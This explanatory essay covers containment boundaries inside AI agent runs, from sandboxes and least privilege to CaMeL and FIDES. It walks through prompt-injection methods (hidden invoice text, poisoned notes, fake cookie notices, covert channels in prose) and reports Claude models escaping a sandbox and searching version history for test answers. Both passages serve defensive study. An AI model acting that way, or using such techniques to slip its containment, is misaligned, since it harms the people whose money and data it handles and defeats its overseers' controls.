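# Containment boundaries inside a single autonomous agent run

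## What a containment boundary is and what it can stop

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act. It reads files and messages, runs other programs, takes in the results, and continues until it finishes its task. An agent run is one execution of an agent on one task, from the instruction to the final result. A run can involve hundreds of actions, mix private data with text from strangers, and end in an action nobody can undo, such as a bank transfer.

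A containment boundary is a limit, enforced outside the model, on what one part of a run can read, change or pass on. It is meant to keep a mistake, an attack or misconduct in that part from damaging the rest. Engineers have long built similar boundaries into ships, operating systems and databases. It is less clear how well they work inside an agent run, where one model often does every part of the work and the parts communicate in ordinary prose.

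### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a company has an agent handle its supplier invoices. Every morning the agent reads the suppliers' emails, matches each invoice to a purchase order, updates the ledger and sends the payments.

The model only produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, does everything else, including building the model's input, carrying out its requests and keeping its state. To look up a purchase order, the model writes a structured request called a tool call. The harness runs the query and adds the answer to the context, which is the text available to the model when it chooses its next step. OpenAI notes in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (2026) that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one turn and so exhaust its context window, the most text a model can handle in one call.

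Limits also belong in the harness. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) lists maximum step counts, cost ceilings, timeouts, sandboxes and permission rules among the harness's usual controls. A harness check that rejects payments to new accounts works whatever the model writes, provided the check has no bug, whereas a prompt instruction such as "never pay a new account" depends on the model obeying it.

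In an undivided run, one context holds everything and every step can use every tool. A supplier's email from the start of the run is still there when the model writes the payment order. The company could instead divide the run into four subtasks, each with its own goal, inputs and outputs:

| Subtask | Reads | Must be able to | Could cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read emails | Supplier emails and attachments | Open the mailbox | Leaked correspondence, false invoice data |
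| Match invoices | Invoice data, purchase orders | Query the order database | Approval of a bill nobody owes |
| Update ledger | Matched invoices | Write ledger entries | Corrupt accounts |
| Send payments | Approved entries, bank details | Pay from the company account | Lost money |

A subagent, a separate model session with its own context, can carry out each of these. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a subagent also has its own tool access and permissions, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. Its intermediate results stay inside it and only its final message goes back to the parent session, according to other Anthropic developer documentation. The email subagent could therefore return a supplier number, an amount and a due date, and the payment subagent would never receive the email. But separate contexts provide little containment if all four subagents still have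 access to the payment tool.

### Three causes of harm

Some harm comes from ordinary errors by the model, such as reading 1,500 as 15,000 or matching an invoice to the wrong order. Nobody intends these errors, and nothing steers them towards the most valuable target.

In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts instructions in text that the agent is supposed to treat as data, and the agent follows them. For example, an invoice might include white text on a white page telling the agent that the supplier has changed banks and that it should update the account number before paying. The attacker can choose the wording, try repeatedly, and target whichever boundary looks weakest.

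In misalignment, the model itself pursues something its user or operator did not want. This does not require malice. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) includes examples of Claude models that escaped a sandbox to complete a task and that searched a project's version history for the answers to a coding test. An invoice agent told to clear the backlog by noon might mark unmatched invoices as matched. Anthropic lists user misuse as a separate category of risk. Inner boundaries are less effective against misuse because the harmful instruction is the task of the whole run.

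Research on dependable computing has a vocabulary for how harm travels from one part to the next. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004), in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, define three terms:

- A failure is an event in which the service a system delivers deviates from correct service.
- An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. (This is narrower than "ordinary error" above, which just means a mistake.)
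- A fault is the actual or supposed cause of an error. It can lie dormant until some input activates it.

Suppose the model tends to misread decimal commas. This fault is dormant until a German invoice arrives. The wrong amount in the invoice-matching subtask's state is then an error, and the subtask fails when it passes that amount on. For the ledger subtask, the wrong amount is an external fault, and the sequence repeats until money leaves the bank and the whole run has failed. Many errors never get that far because a later step overwrites them or never uses them. A containment boundary is a place to break the chain between one subtask's failure and the next subtask's error. It does not prevent the original misreading.

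The same terms fit an attack. The hostile email is an external fault, and it does harm only because of an internal fault, or vulnerability, which is the model's tendency to follow instructions it finds in data. The terms fit misalignment less well, because Avižienis and colleagues reserve "malicious" for faults that people introduce to cause harm, and nobody introduced the misalignment for that purpose. In their scheme a misaligned model would probably count as a nonmalicious development fault, yet its effects can resemble those of a dishonest employee's actions.

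### Four ways of dividing a run

A **bulkhead**, named after the partitions that confine flooding to one section of a ship's hull, limits the damage that can spread through shared resources and shared state. The standard example in Microsoft's *Bulkhead pattern* is an application that calls several services and keeps a separate pool of connections for each, so that a service that hangs can use up only its own pool. The invoice agent could have a separate allowance of time, tool calls and working files for each subtask. Context is worth partitioning too, since Zhou and colleagues call it the scarcest shared resource in an agent system. A 400-page attachment would then fill the email subagent's context but not the payment subagent's. A bulkhead doesn't stop errors in data that has to pass between subtasks, so a wrong amount in the right format would still reach the ledger. Microsoft advises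 against the pattern where its less efficient use of resources is unacceptable or its added complexity is unnecessary.

A **sandbox** is an environment with enforced limits on files, processes and network access, so a script that the matching subtask writes to parse a spreadsheet can run in a place that holds no payment credentials. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* (2026) describes an early design that ran the model's code in the same container as the access tokens, so a prompt injection only had to get Claude to read its own environment to obtain them. The engineers then moved the tokens out of the sandboxed code's reach. A sandbox does not stop harm done through a permitted route. In one case that Anthropic describes, the network rules correctly allowed traffic to the company's own programming interface, and hidden instructions in a file led Claude to upload the user's documents through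 it to an attacker's account. A fraudulent payment through the bank's genuine interface would be the same kind of harm.

A **transaction** limits lasting effects by grouping actions so that they either all take effect (the transaction commits) or leave no effects behind (it aborts), as Gray (1981) defines it in *The Transaction Concept*. If the agent crashes after writing a debit and before writing the matching credit, the database removes the debit. Gray separates "protected" actions, which the system can and must undo on an abort, from "real" actions, which it cannot undo once they have happened, such as a cash dispenser paying out. A bank transfer is much like a real action, so a careful design delays it until every earlier step has succeeded. After a commit, the only remedy is compensation, a later action that offsets the effect, such as Gray's example of a further payment to someone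 who was underpaid. Compensation is harder when the money has gone to a thief. Transactions also don't prevent work that is complete but wrong. A payment to the wrong account commits like any other, and rollback helps only if somebody notices the error before the commit.

**Least privilege** limits authority. Each part holds only the permissions its own work requires, so the email subtask cannot pay anyone and the payment subtask cannot open the mailbox. What remains is the subtask's reach, meaning everything it could damage or disclose if it went wrong. Many authors call this the blast radius. *Bounded Agents* (2026) has an exact definition of its maximum, for a subagent p with scope S(p):

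BR(p) = R(S(p)) ∩ {r : blast(r) ≤ β_max(p) − β_consumed(p)}

The subagent's set contains every resource r in its scope whose damage score fits within its remaining damage budget. Each resource gets a score between 0 and 1 at deployment, and the system updates the budget before each action. A parent can't give a subagent a wider scope or a larger budget than its own, so the subagent's set always lies within the parent's. The paper proves this by induction along the chain of delegation and concludes that scope and budget limit the damage a compromised subagent can do.

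The bound is only as reliable as the damage scores and the software that enforces it. It also covers only the damage a subagent can do directly. The payment subtask must be able to pay, so an attacker who controls it can also make payments, up to the company's cap. An email subagent with no authority at all can still report a false invoice, which another part of the run with payment authority then pays. Anthropic calls this risk trust escalation and warns that developers may trust a subagent's output more than raw tool results because it came from their own system.

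### Inner boundaries and the outer perimeter

All four methods can work around the whole run or between its parts. An outer perimeter could be a virtual machine around the entire invoice agent, a list of web addresses it may contact, or a daily spending cap. An inner boundary could separate the subtask that reads strangers' emails from the one that can make payments.

The perimeter has to allow everything the run legitimately does, so the invoice agent's perimeter must include the mailbox, the ledger and the bank account. Even a flawless perimeter would keep a hijacked agent off the company's other machines but wouldn't stop it from paying a fraudster. Anthropic acknowledges the same limit in Claude Cowork, its desktop agent for office work. A virtual machine restricts Claude to the folder the user has chosen, but a compromised Claude could damage anything in that folder.

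Designers can nest several layers of containment. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) lists a process sandbox, filesystem isolation, network restrictions, rate limits and budget caps, and notes that tighter containment also makes the agent less capable. Designers therefore want the tightest sandbox in which the agent can still do its job. In an undivided run, one sandbox has to allow everything the four subtasks need, whereas a divided run can have a different sandbox for each, which is the main attraction of inner boundaries. This difference also means that a good test result for a perimeter is weak evidence about inner boundaries.

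A finer classification comes from Jing, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*, a survey of research up to June 2026. They distinguish five boundaries:

- user-agent, where a user's text should remain a request and not override the system's rules;
- agent-tool, where outside capabilities should not take over the agent's decisions;
- agent-execution, where a decision becomes a real action;
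- agent-agent, where one agent's message should not control another;
- system-environment, where web pages, documents and emails should remain observations.

Each boundary has a contract that specifies what trust, authority, capability and state may cross it, and only a transfer that exceeds the contract is a violation. Jing and colleagues classify every attack by the first boundary it violates, so a poisoned supplier email is a system-environment failure even though the money leaves through a payment tool. This rule is good for tracing causes, but later boundaries matter just as much for limiting damage, because some hostile emails will get through.

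The five categories do not correspond neatly to the distinction between inner and outer boundaries. Agent-agent boundaries are inner ones when the agents are subagents of one run, while tool and execution boundaries can enclose either the whole run or a single subtask. The survey finds fairly mature benchmarks for attacks through user input and outside content. Work on execution controls, isolation between agents and how attacks spread across boundaries is less systematic, so there is less evidence about much of what inner boundaries are supposed to do.

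### An illustrative model of expected loss

Anthropic splits an agent's risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do. A toy model with invented numbers shows how dividing a run affects both. Suppose the invoice agent has four subtasks, each with an independent 1% chance of compromise during a run, and the company has ten assets at stake, each worth 1.

If the run is undivided, a compromise anywhere reaches all ten assets. The chance of at least one compromise is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%, and the expected loss is (1 − 0.99⁴) × 10 = 0.394.

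Dividing the assets evenly, 2.5 to each subtask, with perfect boundaries between them, reduces the expected loss to 4 × 0.01 × 2.5 = 0.10. Compromises are as frequent as before, so the whole improvement comes from each one reaching fewer assets.

Real boundaries leak, so let q be the probability that a compromised subtask passes control to all the others. The expected loss is then about 0.04 × (2.5 + 7.5q). At q = 0.1 it is 0.13, and at q = 0.5 it is 0.25, which means more than half of the benefit has gone. At q = 1 the division achieves nothing. (The formula gives 0.40 there instead of 0.394, because it counts twice the rare runs in which two subtasks fall separately.)

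An even split is unrealistic, since the email subtask reads most of the text from strangers. If that subtask carries the entire 4% risk and the company gives it access to only one asset, the expected loss becomes 0.04 × (1 + 9q). With perfect boundaries (q = 0), the loss is 0.04, much lower than the 0.10 for an even split. At q = 0.5, it is 0.22, only slightly lower than the even split's 0.25. Taking permissions away from the exposed subtask therefore helps mainly when the other subtasks do not act on whatever it outputs.

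The 1% is arbitrary, and no single figure would be adequate against a determined attacker, because the chance of success rises with repeated attempts. Anthropic reports that on one prompt-injection benchmark, attacks on its model Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. It is also doubtful that the four subtasks are independent when the same model runs them all.

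Evidence about any method of division concerns the chance of compromise, the reach, or q. Better training against prompt injection lowers the chance of compromise. Narrower permissions and tighter sandboxes reduce the reach, and so does a transaction that undoes a bad ledger entry before anyone relies on it. Restrictions on what one subtask may send to another lower q. Of the three, q is the hardest to measure, because an experimenter has to follow the damage beyond the subtask where it began, and a single attack success rate for the whole system does not separate q from the chance of the initial compromise.

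## The record of compartments in conventional software

Programmers have divided operating systems, mail servers and browsers into compartments for decades. Most of the evidence from this work concerns reach, meaning what an attacker can damage from inside one compartment. Less of it concerns q, the chance that the attack crosses into the next one.

### Three early papers

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) set out eight design principles, including least privilege. Its example is an airline where a reservation agent can book and cancel seats for passengers whose names he can supply, but only a boarding agent can print the passenger list for a flight. If the police ask the reservation agent for a list, he has to send them to a manager because he can't produce one. Least privilege helps a designer decide where to put boundaries, but some other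 mechanism has to provide them. Another of the principles, complete mediation, requires a check on every access to every object. Least common mechanism means sharing as little as possible between users, because anything they share can carry information from one to another.

Restricting what a program can read and write does not stop every leak. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives confidential data to someone else's program, such as a tax calculator. Even if the program can access only that data, it can pass some of it to its owner through the bill. A bill between $0.01 and $10.24 can take 1,024 values, enough to carry 10 bits. The program can also vary how heavily it loads the computer while an accomplice program measures the slowdown. Lampson called the bill a legitimate channel and the slowdown a covert one, since nobody meant it for communication.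 He noted that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, usually leaves the customer with no evidence.

Forbidding the program to call any other program would be enough to confine it, but Lampson thought this impractical. He proposed that any untrusted program it calls must also be confined, and that the customer must determine what goes into the bill and the covert channels. According to lecture slides from Purdue University, Steven Lipner concluded in a 1975 reply that designers could close the storage and legitimate channels with little overhead, but that closing the covert ones seemed to require an unreasonable loss of performance.

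The third problem arises when a program has its own permissions and also acts on requests from others. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about a compiler at a company that sold computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and it had no way to indicate to the operating system whose authority it was using.

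Hardy's remedy was the capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The user would have needed to supply a capability for the billing file, and had none. The invoice agent's payment subtask is a deputy of this kind. It has the authority to pay and takes the account number from subtasks that read strangers' emails. In a capability-style design, it would accept only references to supplier records that somebody has already verified. A hijacked email subtask could then cause a payment to the wrong supplier, but not to a new account.

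### OpenSSH

OpenSSH lets people log in to a computer remotely. Its server needs superuser privilege, or practically unlimited authority over the machine, for tasks such as checking passwords and opening terminals. In early versions, the process with this privilege also parsed whatever strangers sent over the network, so one exploitable parsing bug could give an attacker control of the machine.

In *Preventing Privilege Escalation*, Provos, Friedl and Honeyman (2003) describe splitting this process into an unprivileged child and a privileged monitor. The child handles the network traffic. It runs under an otherwise unused user identity, and its entire file system is an empty, read-only directory. The monitor performs the few operations that require authority, and only when the child requests them. For example, when the child needs a signature made with the server's private key to prove the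 server's identity, it sends the monitor the data to sign and receives the signature, but never the key.

The monitor also tracks how far the login has got. At the start it accepts one request for key-exchange parameters and one for a signature. After the key exchange it accepts only a request to look up the user's name, and after that only authentication requests. Any other request makes the monitor shut down. When the user has logged in, the first child exits and the monitor starts a new one with that user's privileges.

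Provos and colleagues went through five known flaws, each of which had let an attacker become superuser, and worked out what the attacker would have gained after the split:

| Flaw | Did the attacker need a login? | Privileges left to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Integer overflow in a check on network packets | No | None |
| Bug in the zlib compression library | No | None |
| Bug in challenge-response authentication | No | None |
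| Off-by-one error in the channel code | Yes | Those of the attacker's own account |
| Bug in passing Kerberos tickets | Yes | Those of the attacker's own account |

The designers did this analysis themselves, on paper, without testing any attacks. But some of the flaws were unknown when they built the split, so they could not have designed around them. The zlib case is also useful evidence because the bug was in third-party code, so an audit of OpenSSH itself would not have found it.

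Splitting OpenSSH into privileged and unprivileged processes changed about 950 of its 44,000 existing lines and added about 3,000. A login with compression took 0.777 seconds instead of 0.775. About two thirds of the code, counting libraries, ran without privilege after the split. Provos and colleagues inferred that two thirds of future bugs would not give attackers extra privilege, which assumes that bugs are spread evenly through the code. An attacker who hijacks an unprivileged child process can still open network connections from the machine or try to exhaust its resources. OpenSSH has since made privilege separation mandatory.

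### Chromium

Chromium, the open-source browser that Google Chrome is built on, applied the same idea to a much larger program. A sandboxed rendering engine parses web pages and runs their scripts, while a browser kernel handles files, the network and the screen. *The Security Architecture of the Chromium Browser* (Barth, Jackson and Reis, 2008) examines the flaws that Internet Explorer, Firefox and Safari had patched over the previous year and considers which part of Chromium each would have been in.

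Of 129 flaws, 87 would have been in the rendering engine. Fifty-four of the 129 were of the most serious kind, which lets an attacker run any code. The sandbox would have mitigated 38 of those 54, or 70.4%. Another 11 were in the browser kernel, and Barth and colleagues could not place the remaining five. Eight of the 11 kernel flaws came from poorly checked inputs to system calls that the browser has to make anyway, so more sandboxing would not have helped with them.

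"Mitigated" here refers only to what the division was meant to prevent, which was an attacker installing malware, recording keystrokes in other programs or stealing files. It did not isolate websites from each other, so an attacker who took over a rendering engine could obtain the cookies for every site and the user's saved passwords. The 70% figure would have been little comfort to someone whose valuables were in online accounts. In terms of an agent run, Chromium contained the web as a whole well but only weakly separated the sites within it.

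After building the sandbox, Barth and colleagues also got an unplanned test of it when they learned that Chromium's XML parser let a malicious page request other files and web addresses. When they tried an exploit, the browser kernel blocked access to files on the user's disk, as designed, but it fetched pages from other websites, which the sandbox was not designed to prevent.

Chromium's developers have since divided the browser further. According to Chromium's *Security for Agents*, it now has separate processes for graphics and the network, and potentially many renderers. However, Google's engineers reported that they were reaching the limits of what sandboxing and site isolation could do, according to TechSpot's *Google says 70 percent of serious security bugs are memory safety issues*, which covers a Google review of 912 serious bugs since 2015.

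### The qmail objection

Daniel Bernstein wrote qmail because he was sick of the security holes in Sendmail, then the most popular mail server. He divided qmail into processes with separate user identities, and in 1997 he offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in it. Ten years later nobody had claimed the money. *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (Bernstein, 2007) attributes this record to qmail being a small program with very few bugs. It gives the separate privileges no credit and calls minimising privilege a distraction.

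His main example is a helper program in the Netscape browser that looked up the network addresses of websites. Researchers had confined it so that it couldn't read the disk. An attacker who hijacked the helper could still falsify the addresses it returned and steal the user's web connections, so the bug that allowed the hijacking was still a security hole.

This objection is strong against a carelessly chosen boundary but weaker against boundaries in general. Bernstein concedes that minimising privilege might reduce the damage from some holes, and a containment boundary is meant to reduce damage. He also recommends a stricter kind of isolation. For example, the code that extracts an address from an email could be allowed to read only that email and output only one string. An attacker who took complete control of the code could choose the string, but they could already do that by writing the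 email, so the bug that gave them control would not matter to security.

That test is stricter than least privilege, and it is useful for agents. A subtask passes if hijacking it would let an attacker do nothing that supplying its input did not already allow. An email subtask that reads the whole morning's mail fails, even if it has no tools, because one supplier's hidden instructions could change the amount on another supplier's invoice. If the harness starts a fresh session for each email, a hostile supplier can falsify only its own invoice. Bernstein makes the same point about mail programs and advises keeping data from different sources apart for as long as possible before merging it.

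Bernstein admits that qmail failed this test, since a bug anywhere in the code could have been a security hole. In May 2020 the security company Qualys published an advisory, *Remote Code Execution in qmail (CVE-2005-1513)*, subtitled "15 years later". According to Qualys, Bernstein considered the vulnerability a flaw in the operating system's startup scripts, not in qmail. Wherever the fault lies, a program that relies on having no exploitable bugs has little protection once somebody finds one.

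In terms of the expected-loss model, Bernstein wanted to lower the chance of a compromise, and Provos and colleagues wanted to reduce its reach. A programmer can do both. An agent developer will find it harder to follow Bernstein's first recommendation, because they can't find and correct a model's tendency to obey text it reads as they would a faulty line of code. His stricter isolation, however, does not depend on fixing the model.

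### Flaws at the interfaces

Each new boundary adds an interface, which can have its own flaws. In an undivided program, programmers usually assume that one function will pass sensible values to another. After a split, an attacker may control the caller, and any length, file name or memory address it passes may be malicious. Provos and colleagues saw this risk, so their monitor accepts few requests and checks each one strictly.

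In *Assessing the Impact of Interface Vulnerabilities in Compartmentalized Software*, Lefeuvre and colleagues (2023) measured how common these vulnerabilities are. They built a tool that corrupts the data crossing a boundary, applied it to 36 possible interfaces in 25 popular applications, and found 629 vulnerabilities. The size of an interface did not predict how many it had. The count is a reason for caution when dividing existing code along its original internal boundaries. It is less informative about an interface like OpenSSH's, whose designers expected the other side to be hostile.

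Compartments are still not routine in conventional software, although OpenSSH and Chromium use them. *SoK: Software Compartmentalization* (2025), by Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues, reviews 211 research efforts and 61 compartmentalised systems in mainstream use. Developers of the mainstream systems mostly draw the boundaries by hand, enforce them with older mechanisms, and have adopted little of the recent research. The review also recommends giving more weight to confused deputies in threat models.

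### Bulkheads in service design

The compartments described so far defend against attackers. Engineers who run large online services use bulkheads mainly to contain ordinary faults, especially a single slow component that could bring down everything else.

Suppose a web shop's server can handle 100 requests at once and relies on separate services for payments, stock and recommendations. The recommendation service hangs while 20 requests a second are going to it. Each of those requests occupies a slot indefinitely, so after five seconds at most the shop can't take payments either. If recommendations have a separate pool of 20 slots, the stuck requests fill only those and leave 80 for the rest.

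A timeout releases a slot after a fixed wait. With a two-second timeout, 20 requests a second occupy about 40 slots at any moment, and the shop keeps working even without separate pools. At 60 requests a second, they would need 120 slots and the shop would fail. After repeated failures, a circuit breaker stops sending requests to the faulty service and returns an error immediately. After a pause, it lets a trial request through to check whether the service has recovered.

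Timeouts and circuit breakers apply to agent runs as easily as separate allowances do. A harness can end a subtask that takes too long and stop calling a tool that keeps failing. But like bulkheads, they don't catch false data, such as a wrong invoice amount, that arrives on time. Undoing a failed step's effects requires other methods, such as database transactions.

### What carries over to agents

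The enforcement methods used in conventional software could in principle work inside an agent, since its tools are ordinary software, but few agents use them internally. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) looked in the software around the model for counterparts to 116 mechanisms from operating-system textbooks. Only 11 had a full equivalent and 65 had none. Most of the missing ones were protections such as privilege separation and resource quotas. Existing defences mostly confine the agent as a whole or vet its extensions.

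Li and colleagues also ran experiments on three coding agents: Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. When the file tool refused a write, the same write succeeded through the shell, which breaches complete mediation. Subagents inherited their parent's permissions. Since Anthropic's documentation describes separate tool access for Claude Code's subagents, least privilege there probably depends on a developer configuring it. Conventional engineering could close these gaps. The experiments tested whether boundaries held and did not measure how often attacks succeed.

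Permissions are harder to set for an agent because it makes its plan during the run. Provos and colleagues could list every request the child would ever need, and in what order, because the login protocol fixes both. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a browser agent asked to comment on issue 745 in a software project. The agent needs only to open that page and write in the comment box. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the harness could clear the agent's context and work out new permissions from scratch, which is safe but throws away the agent's work. Or it could extend the old permissions while the context contains text from strangers, who may have written that text to influence the decision.

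Older software has some of this difficulty too. Saltzer and Schroeder warned that protection becomes much more complex when permissions change at a running program's request. Chromium handles file uploads neatly. A web page can't upload a file from the user's disk until the user picks it in a dialog box, and that choice grants the permission. The browser kernel displays the dialog, so a hijacked rendering engine can't forge the choice. An agent could get some permissions this way, but if the user had to approve every step, delegating the task would save little work. Routine work needs fewer such approvals. The invoice agent does much the same thing every morning, so its developer could list its permissions almost as completely as the designers of OpenSSH did.

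Agents also differ in that the component making the decisions is unpredictable. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that security engineers normally build on a small trusted core that behaves the same way every time. If a model decides which requests to allow and is right 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the other 1%. Using one model for every subtask also violates the principle of least common mechanism. A bug in Chromium's image decoder doesn't help an attacker against the browser kernel, which never decodes images from the web. But malicious text that works on the email subagent may well work on the payment subagent too, if it reaches it.

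Whether it gets that far depends on the interface. Each request to OpenSSH's monitor begins with its length and a type number, and the monitor can check both against a table. Subagents usually exchange prose, which can't be checked this way. Prose can also carry hidden data, like the bill in Lampson's example, but has room for more. A hijacked subtask that can choose among four equally natural wordings at 100 points in a report can hide 200 bits in it, more than enough for a 128-bit encryption key. The developer of the invoice agent can avoid most of this by allowing only a supplier number, an amount and a date to pass from the email subtask to the next. This restriction wouldn't work for a subtask that has to explain why a supplier is complaining.

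## Proofs that untrusted data cannot steer the run

Even if only a supplier number, an amount and a date can pass between subtasks, some part of the run has to decide what to do with them. If the model that decides has also read the supplier's email, the supplier may be able to influence it. Several research systems avoid this by having a model write the plan before any untrusted text arrives and keeping such text away from that model afterwards. Researchers can prove security properties of this design that they can't prove of a model trained to ignore injected instructions. The properties proved so far don't rule out every prompt injection, and they can stop holding when agents call other agents.

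### Separating planning from reading

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed using two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted content. A quarantined model reads the untrusted content and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, runs the tools and passes things between the models.

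The controller hides content from the privileged model behind variable names. To summarise the user's latest email, the privileged model instructs the controller to fetch the email, store it as $VAR1, and have the quarantined model summarise $VAR1. The controller stores the summary as $VAR2, and the privileged model instructs it to display $VAR2. The privileged model never reads the email or the summary. Willison allows an exception when the quarantined model only has to pick from a fixed list of categories, because the controller can check that the answer is on the list before passing it to the privileged model.

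Willison called the proposal "pretty bad", partly because a single mistake that leaks untrusted text to the privileged model would waste the whole effort. Two years later, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out another weakness, with an example that Willison (2025) recounts in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*. A user asks the assistant to send Bob a document and says that Bob's address is in the meeting notes. The quarantined model extracts the address. Anyone who can edit the notes can make it return a different one, and the privileged model, following its plan exactly, sends the document to the attacker.

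### CaMeL

Debenedetti and colleagues designed CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) to close this gap. It keeps the two models, but the privileged one, the planner, writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python. An interpreter runs the program, calls the tools and keeps track of where each value came from. For the invoice agent, the program might look like this:

```
for email in get_supplier_emails(today):
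    invoice = ask_reader("Find the order number and amount", email)
    order = get_purchase_order(invoice.order_number)
    supplier = get_supplier_record(order.supplier_number)
    if invoice.amount == order.amount:
        write_ledger(order)
        send_payment(to=supplier.account, amount=order.amount)
```

Here `ask_reader` calls the quarantined model. Suppose an email contains hidden text telling the agent to change the supplier's bank details. The quarantined model may well follow that instruction, but it can return only an order number and an amount. No line of the program changes bank details, and the email cannot add one. In the expected-loss model, the design lowers q, the chance that a compromise spreads, but leaves the part that reads emails as easy to compromise as before.

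The tracking is meant for cases like Bob's address. Each value carries tags, called capabilities, that record its sources and who may read it. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), a CaMeL policy is a Python function that receives the requested tool call, its arguments and their tags, and returns "allow" or "deny". A policy for sending email might require a trusted recipient. Bob's address comes from the notes, so the interpreter would refuse to send the document or ask the user first.

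Someone has to work out a policy that suits the task. In the invoice program, the account number comes from the company's own records, but the email determines which record the program looks up, so a careful tracker counts the email among the account number's sources. If the company allows payments only to accounts that no email has influenced, the agent can never pay anyone. Allowing payments to any account already in the supplier records works better here.

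Debenedetti and colleagues acknowledge this burden. They conclude that prompt injection is still not solved, because users have to write and maintain the policies and may approve requests carelessly when they get too many. Stanley, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *An AI Agent Execution Environment to Safeguard User Data*, add that CaMeL needs correct trust labels and a trustworthy planning model. They also note that CaMeL's planner can't look at results and plan again, which lowers the system's success rate.

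### FIDES

Microsoft's FIDES keeps more of the usual agent loop. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, have the planner choose one action at a time and attach two labels to every piece of data:

- Integrity is either trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted.
- Confidentiality is either public or secret, or, more finely, a set of people who may read the data. Anything derived from two sources may go only to people who are in both sets.

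If the accountants and the finance director may read the bank details, and the accountants and the supplier may read the invoice, only the accountants may read a document that combines the two.

FIDES checks these labels before each tool call. One policy allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it and its arguments both came from trusted data. Another, the confidentiality policy, allows data to be sent through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is permitted to see that data. Costa and colleagues point out that the confidentiality policy doesn't prevent prompt injection by itself, though it limits what an injection can disclose.

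In an ordinary agent with these labels, reading one email makes the whole context untrusted, and the agent can't take any consequential action afterwards. FIDES therefore puts a tool's result in a variable whenever showing it to the planner would change the context's label. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. If the answer can only be yes or no, such as whether an email contains a meeting request, a policy may let the planner see it and act on it. An attacker can make that answer wrong but can't fit an instruction into one bit. The number of such answers needs a limit, however, since 20 of them can distinguish about a million cases.

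Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides attacks in the data that tools return. It has 97 user tasks in four simulated environments (office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging). With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies switched off, and none against FIDES with them on. These counts exclude cases that the benchmark had misjudged.

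The policies cut an ordinary agent's completion rate on the banking tasks from 98.8% to 37.5%. FIDES with policies completed 52.5%, so hiding data in variables recovered some of the loss. GPT-4o is an old model, and OpenAI's o1 already made better use of the variables in the same study.

Whether a system plans once or at every step also affects how many tokens it uses. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted CaMeL and FIDES to agents that operate a computer through its screen. They reported a token overhead of 1.88 times an undefended agent's usage for CaMeL and 29.6 times for FIDES, which sends the planner the full history at every step.

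### What control-flow integrity guarantees

The property that protects the invoice program from extra tool calls is control-flow integrity. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, define it in two steps:

- A control-flow plan is a program, fixed in advance, that determines which tools the agent calls and in what order, given the values that earlier steps produce.
- An agent has control-flow integrity if its execution stays within a control-flow plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as descriptions of the tools.

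CaMeL has this property because untrusted text can't affect the program its planner writes, and its interpreter runs only that program. The planner reads only the user's request and the tool descriptions, so it makes no difference how persuasive an injection is or how many times the attacker tries.

An attacker can still put wrong values into a permitted action, which CaMeL's policies are meant to prevent. The attacker can also influence which of the program's branches runs. In the invoice program, for example, the amount on the invoice determines whether the agent pays. Foerster and colleagues call this kind of attack branch steering.

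Branch steering is a bigger problem in the agents Foerster and colleagues studied. A planner that can't see the screen has to prepare for everything that might appear on it, and their plans averaged 39.7 branches, compared with 3.7 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. Many included a routine for dismissing cookie notices, so the researchers put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent clicked it and went to a site the attacker had chosen. Comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying structure caught this in some advertisements but not others, and a second model struggled to tell fake notices from real ones. The researchers used no data-flow policies, because the same click could log in to an account or delete it, so a policy would have no fixed meaning to check. With five attempts per task, the isolated agents retained up to 57% of frontier models' performance.

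A plan can also contain so many branches that the guarantee is nearly worthless. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found an example when they reran CaMeL with its policies off. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it precisely. The planner wrote a loop with a branch for each tool, so whoever controlled the file could call any of them. This doesn't violate control-flow integrity as defined above.

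The value of the guarantee therefore depends on the plan. Garby and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's 144 pairings of a banking task with an attack into two groups. In 97 of them, the attack needs a tool call or file read that a sensible plan for the task would never include, so separating planning from reading is normally enough. In the other 47, the plan already contains what the attacker needs, and the defence depends on policies.

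### A stronger guarantee

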